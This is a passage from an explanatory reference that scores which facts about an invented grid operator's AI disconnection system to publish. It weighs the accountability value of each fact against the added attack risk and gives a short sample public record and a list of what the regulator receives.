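*A* measures, from 0 to 5, how clearly the fact shows who decides and who answers for the result. *C* measures, also from 0 to 5, how far the fact lets outsiders check that the operator kept to its limits. *N* is the share of the information that is not already public, from 0 to 1. It multiplies the other two because repeating public information achieves nothing, however important it is.

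The second number is the added risk, *R*:

*R* = *U* × *D* × *F*

*U* is attacker uplift, measured as extra successful attacks for every 100 serious attempts that would have happened anyway. It includes attacks the disclosure makes easier and attacks it attracts. *D* is the number of customers who could lose power, in hundreds of thousands. *F* is the share of the risk that remains after the operator has done what it can, such as delaying publication or changing a setting. One unit of *R* therefore means an average of 1,000 more customers lose power per serious attempt.

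The authority level of the invented grid operator's AI shows who decides (*A* = 4) and gives outsiders limits they can check (*C* = 5). People can infer some of this from past power cuts (*N* = 0.9), so *V* is 8.1. If publishing it leads to one extra successful attack per 1,000 attempts, *U* is 0.1. Separate equipment caps disconnections at a tenth of the two million customers (*D* = 2), and no further fix is available (*F* = 1), so *R* is 0.2, or 200 customers per attempt. Dividing 8.1 by 0.2 gives a score of about 41.

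The table scores fourteen facts. It scores the existence of an override separately from its exact timing, and the existence of a fallback separately from its capacity. It includes incidents in the yearly figures. The scores are this reference's own judgments, and nobody has measured them. Each range shows how the score changes between a low and a high estimate of uplift, the least certain input.

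| Fact | Value, *V* | Risk, *R* | Score, *V* ÷ *R* | Range | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountable person | (5 + 1) × 0.8 = 4.8 | 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 48 | 12–96 | Shows who answers; staff can guard against fraudulent emails |
| 2. Authority level | (4 + 5) × 0.9 = 8.1 | 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 | 41 | 8–81 | Sets the limits that outsiders check; gives no way in |
| 3. Existence and purpose | (3 + 1) × 1 = 4 | 0.05 × 2 × 1 = 0.1 | 40 | 10–100 | Nobody can ask about a system they have never heard of |
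| 4. Existence of an override and a fallback | (3 + 3) × 1 = 6 | 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 | 30 | 6–60 | Shows which human can step in |
| 5. Changes of authority | (2 + 4) × 0.8 = 4.8 | 0.1 × 2 × 1 = 0.2 | 24 | 6–48 | Reveals when the AI gained power, and why |
| 6. Yearly counts, published late | (1 + 5) × 1 = 6 | 0.4 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 15 | 6–30 | Shows the authority in use; delay hides current conditions |
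| 7. Audit verdict | (1 + 5) × 0.9 = 5.4 | 0.6 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 9 | 3–27 | Tests the limits; a bad verdict may mark a weak operator |
| 8. Error rates | (0 + 4) × 1 = 4 | 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 | 4 | 1–10 | Reveals poor decisions, but also how easily the system is fooled |
| 9. Supplier's name | (3 + 0) × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1.5 | 0.4–7.5 | Often public already; points to a product to examine |
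| 10. Exact override timing | (1 + 3) × 1 = 4 | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 1 | 0.4–4 | Shows whether the override is realistic, and how fast an attacker must be |
| 11. Fallback capacity | (0 + 2) × 1 = 2 | 0.4 × 20 × 0.5 = 4 | 0.5 | 0.1–2 | If the fallback also fails, the whole grid may collapse |
| 12. Thresholds | (0 + 3) × 1 = 3 | 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 10 | 0.3 | 0.1–1 | Removes the attacker's guesswork |
| 13. Sensor sites | (0 + 1) × 0.8 = 0.8 | 5 × 2 × 1 = 10 | 0.08 | 0.03–0.4 | Tells the public little; sensors are slow to move |
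| 14. Code and model | (0 + 2) × 1 = 2 | 15 × 2 × 1 = 30 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.2 | Lets an attacker search for mistakes in private |

The ranking puts general facts about authority and responsibility first, past results next and technical details last. The evidence on registers, leaks and court cases suggests the same order. This agreement is weak support for the ranking, though, because both the expected order and the scores came from judgment.

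Two works on other kinds of AI disclosure offer some independent support. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), on documentation for AI systems, recommends publishing the design, governance and general hazards, but showing filter thresholds and defence triggers only to trusted readers. Participants at the workshop reported in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others, and less sensitive, than its exact values.

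### Choosing facts under a limit on risk

Suppose the energy regulator allows the operator's public disclosures to add at most 2 units of risk in total. Disclosing the facts with the highest score first usually provides the most accountability within that limit. For example, one fact with an accountability value of 9 might use both units, while two facts with a value of 6 each might use one unit apiece and give a total value of 12.

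The first seven facts in the table have a total risk of 1.8 units and a total value of 39.1. Adding error rates would raise the risk to 2.8, which is over the limit. No other combination under the limit has a higher total value.

The rule can fail because the operator must either publish a fact in full or withhold it. If there were room for either a fact worth 5 for 1 unit or one worth 8 for 2 units, but not both, the rule would pick the first for its higher score, even though the second is worth more. A computer can avoid this mistake by checking all 16,384 possible selections of the fourteen facts.

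Dividing value by risk also ranks trivial facts too high when their risk is close to zero. The colour of the control room's carpet might have a value of 0.1 and a risk of 0.001, which gives it a score of 100, more than double that of the authority level. Requiring a value of at least 2 removes such facts. It also removes the supplier's name and the sensor sites, but neither would have fit under the limit anyway.

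Another solution is to subtract risk from value. The regulator sets a weight for risk, such as 5 points of value per unit of risk, and the operator publishes every fact for which *V* − 5*R* is above zero. With that weight, the authority level ranks first with 7.1, and the carpet scores 0.095. The same seven facts pass. Subtraction needs no minimum value, but someone has to justify the weight.

### Why risk scores mislead

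Many organisations rate risks with a risk matrix, a grid that combines grades for likelihood and severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rank a smaller risk above a larger one. If more likely hazards tend to be less severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random ones.

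The invented operator could easily run into these problems. If a matrix graded any uplift below 1 as "low", the existence of the system (0.05) and its error rates (0.5) would get the same grade despite a tenfold difference. A matrix could also rate both fallback capacity and thresholds "medium", because fallback capacity has low uplift but very high damage, and thresholds have high uplift but less damage.

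*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) recommends using quantities that people can meaningfully multiply, and ranges and probabilities instead of grades. That is why *U* counts attacks and *D* counts customers. The accountability scores are still grades, so a 4 for showing who decides may not be worth twice as much as a 2.

Adding grades also causes problems, as in Ofgem's consultation. The regulator compared three ways to check energy data before publication, scored each from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and added up the scores.

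| Criterion | Central body checks everything | Companies check, central body verifies | Companies check, with better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Data security | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Data quality | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 14 | 16 | 13 |

Ofgem weighted all five criteria equally and preferred the second option because it had the highest total. The document does not explain the equal weighting, even though the consultation was about security. If data security counted double, the first two options would tie at 19. If it counted triple, the first would win by 24 to 22.

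Even experts disagree about scores. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examined the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Of the evaluators surveyed, 85% found the system inconsistent, yet 80% still considered it useful. As a precaution, a security engineer and a consumer representative could score each fact separately and then discuss any large differences. The National Grid form appears to name the same employee as assessor and approver, which may be fine for a harmless dataset but would not be for a disputed one.

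The ranges in the table touch or overlap for 49 of the 91 pairs among the fourteen facts, so the order of the top five means very little. The gap between the top and the bottom is more reliable. The first six facts score at least 6 even on the high estimate of uplift, while the last five score at most 4 even on the low one. The other three facts (the audit verdict, the error rates and the supplier's name) could belong to either group.

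The weights have a limited effect on the ranking. If a reader cared only about checking limits and ignored *A*, the accountable person would fall from first place to sixth, but the same seven facts would still score highest.

### Releasing two facts together

The risks of two facts do not simply add up. The risk of releasing both is:

*R*(both) = *R*(first) + *R*(second) + *X*

*X* is the change in risk from publishing facts together, and it can be negative. For example, a statement of what the AI may decide already reveals that the AI exists, so publishing both facts carries a risk of 0.2 rather than 0.3, the sum of their separate risks.

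*X* is positive when there is a mosaic effect, and AI has made scattered pieces of information easier to combine. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of a user who posts a partly masked acceptance email for a first research paper and, in a separate post, praises the food near campus. An AI agent can combine the posts with the conference's public list of papers to work out where the user studies.

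Disclosing both the authority level and the supplier's name is worrying for the operator. An attacker with both can examine the same product elsewhere, knowing that no engineer will review its first decision. If this leads to two extra successful attacks per 100 attempts, the joint risk is 4, compared with 1.2 for the sum of the separate risks.

The change in the ranking depends on which fact is disclosed first. If the authority level is already public, the supplier's name adds 3.8 units and falls from ninth place to eleventh. If the supplier's name is already public, the authority level adds 3 units, falls from second place to eighth, and exceeds the regulator's limit on its own.

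This is the strongest reason to move the authority level down from near the top, because a procurement notice may well have named the supplier years ago. But an attacker who has found the notice can probably also infer from past power cuts that the AI acts alone, in which case the official statement adds less than 3 units. The operator can also require a second, independent measurement before any disconnection, so that a flaw in the supplier's product is no longer enough to cause one.

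*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) suggests a way to check larger combinations. It counts the fewest separate pieces of information someone needs to reach a sensitive conclusion. An operator could list the most dangerous conclusions about its system, find the smallest set of facts that leads to each, and keep at least one fact in every set confidential.

### A more capable attacker

A better attacker changes the order of the ranking only if they get more out of some facts than others. If every disclosure became ten times as dangerous, every score would fall but the order would stay the same. The table shows which facts would move if an attacker with strong AI tools could search a named product for flaws, write very convincing emails to a named director and manipulate the system's inputs more often.

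| Fact | Uplift multiplied by | New score | Old position | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence and purpose | 1 | 40 | 3 | 1 |
| Existence of an override and a fallback | 2 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Accountable person | 4 | 12 | 1 | 3, tied |
| Changes of authority | 2 | 12 | 5 | 3, tied |
| Authority level | 4 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Exact override timing | 3 | 0.33 | 10 | 9 |
| Supplier's name | 5 | 0.3 | 9 | 10 |

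The other seven disclosures keep their ranks if the uplift to attackers doubles for the counts, verdicts, error rates and sensor sites, and triples for fallback capacity, thresholds and code.

The same five facts still rank highest, and they now use exactly 2 units after allowing for the overlap between existence and authority. The yearly counts and the audit verdict no longer fit under the limit and would have to go only to the regulator. If the operator added a second measurement that halved all the risks, all seven facts would fit again. A stronger attacker is therefore a reason to improve the safeguards before removing facts from the public record.

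### Three hard cases

The supplier's name scores poorly for this operator because the director answers for every disconnection, whoever built the software. The name matters more when the supplier makes decisions itself. SoundThinking's employees decide which gunshot alerts reach the police, so its name would deserve a 5 for showing who decides. Public bodies also have less reason to hide suppliers. In its policy on algorithm records, the UK government expects companies that sell such tools to the public sector to be comfortable with this transparency, and tells buyers to make that clear in their tenders. The invented operator can leave the name out of its public record and give it to the regulator.

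The case for publishing error rates is stronger than their score suggests. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations should disclose how often a system errs in each direction and how the errors are spread across different groups. They say this raises no legitimate concern about gaming and can show whether an organisation's claims to need secrecy serve the public or only itself. They also consider it a warning sign if an operator can't produce an error rate for an important system.

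That argument is about gaming, not sabotage. A saboteur could infer from a high rate of needless disconnections that the system is easy to fool. The rate would also be unreliable for a system that seldom acts. If one of its six autonomous actions was a mistake, the observed rate is 17%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 64%.

A count of mistaken disconnections largely avoids both problems. The customers who lost power already know they did, and the number does not reveal what caused the mistakes. The operator can include that count in its yearly figures and give the regulator the error rates for each kind of fault or weather. The regulator could combine several operators' results and publish a more reliable average.

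Hospitals and people with medical equipment at home need to know whether the service's fallback could cope without the AI. If operators published the exact fallback capacity, an attacker could also work out how large a shortage would overwhelm it. Operators could publish only whether the fallback passed its yearly test, but if they announce passes and stay silent about failures, readers can infer a failure from silence. Ofgem describes the same problem with maps, where an obvious blank suggests that something important is there. The regulator could instead publish the share of all operators that passed, and give each operator that failed a confidential deadline for improvement.

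### The public record

The operator's public record can fit in fewer than 150 words. The dates and numbers are invented.

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | An AI system chooses which customers lose power when demand exceeds supply |
| Sudden shortage | Acts without approval on at most a tenth of customers, never a hospital. The duty engineer can halt further cuts and restore power, but cannot prevent the first |
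| Slow shortage | Proposes districts; cuts power only if the duty engineer approves |
| Fallback | Conventional relays and a rota |
| Who answers | The director of system operations, for every disconnection |
| Changes | Only advised until 1 March 2025. Now acts alone in sudden shortages because engineers cannot respond in time |
| Last year | Acted alone 6 times, once with no real shortage. Engineers cut 2 actions short and refused 3 of 11 proposals |
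| Audit | An independent auditor found every other action within limits |
| Withheld | Trigger readings, sensor sites, exact timings, fallback capacity, code. The regulator can inspect them |
| Complaints | The operator, then the energy regulator |

The "Withheld" entry follows a suggestion in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). The paper's four-level scheme lets researchers temporarily withhold sensitive material if they register that the restriction exists and explain why.

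The energy regulator would receive the rest:

- the exact thresholds, sensor sites and override timings
- the size of the fallback and the results of its tests
- the full log, with the time and place of every disconnection
- error rates by condition, and the auditor's list of open faults
- the supplier's name and the software version
- the operator's own risk scores, with the reasons for them.

Inspectors could examine the code and the model on the operator's premises, because a regulator that kept copies for every grid company would become an attractive target for attackers.

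### Objections to the ranking

Someone who favours withholding can object that the numbers are guesses and that nobody can take back a published fact. If a disclosure helps attackers much more than estimated, the operator will discover this only after an attack.

Disclosing the authority level would still pass at a risk weight of 5 if its uplift were eight times the estimate, but not if it were fifty times. Nobody can rule out the larger error, which might occur if attackers combine the authority level with the supplier's name. The operator can protect itself by first adding the second measurement, then publishing general facts before detailed ones. General statements about security are already common among AI companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 8 of 13 companies disclose the measures they take to stop people from copying or releasing their main model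 without permission.

Supporters of publication object that the formula counts the harm disclosure might cause but not the harm it might prevent, and that an operator with something to hide can inflate the risk. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, urge companies to publish their analyses of what could go wrong with a product and how its design addresses those problems. They accept that sharing such an analysis under a confidentiality agreement is better than nothing, but say the company then loses the assurance that comes from wide review and public discussion.

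The formula does leave out a benefit, and it may be large. Suppose 5 in 100 serious attempts succeed even without any disclosure, and each success cuts off 200,000 customers. The expected harm is 10 units per attempt. If publishing the authority level led the regulator to halve the AI's limit, the harm would fall by 5 units. Even a one-in-ten chance of that would save 0.5 units on average, more than the 0.2 that publication adds. The regulator should therefore estimate prevented harm as well, and set the final scores itself. It can publish the scores for the general facts and let outsiders dispute them.

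Those who prefer restricted disclosure can argue that the accountability values are too high, because if a competent regulator already reads everything, publication should be scored only on what it adds to that review.

Suppose the regulator's review achieves 80% of the possible accountability, so publication adds only a fifth of each value in the table. With risk weighted at 5, four facts still pass: the accountable person, the authority level, the existence of the system, and the existence of an override and a fallback. Changes of authority narrowly fail, and the counts and the verdict fail clearly. A regulator this effective would therefore justify shortening the public record but not eliminating it. If the review achieved 90%, none of the fourteen facts would pass.

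The 80% is especially hard to defend for the authority level, because customers can't interpret the regulator's verdict without knowing that level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers public disclosure much more likely to advance accountability, because it lets journalists, researchers and civil society work alongside the government. A regulator that wants to rely on its own review should first show how many faults it has found and how many of those operators have corrected.
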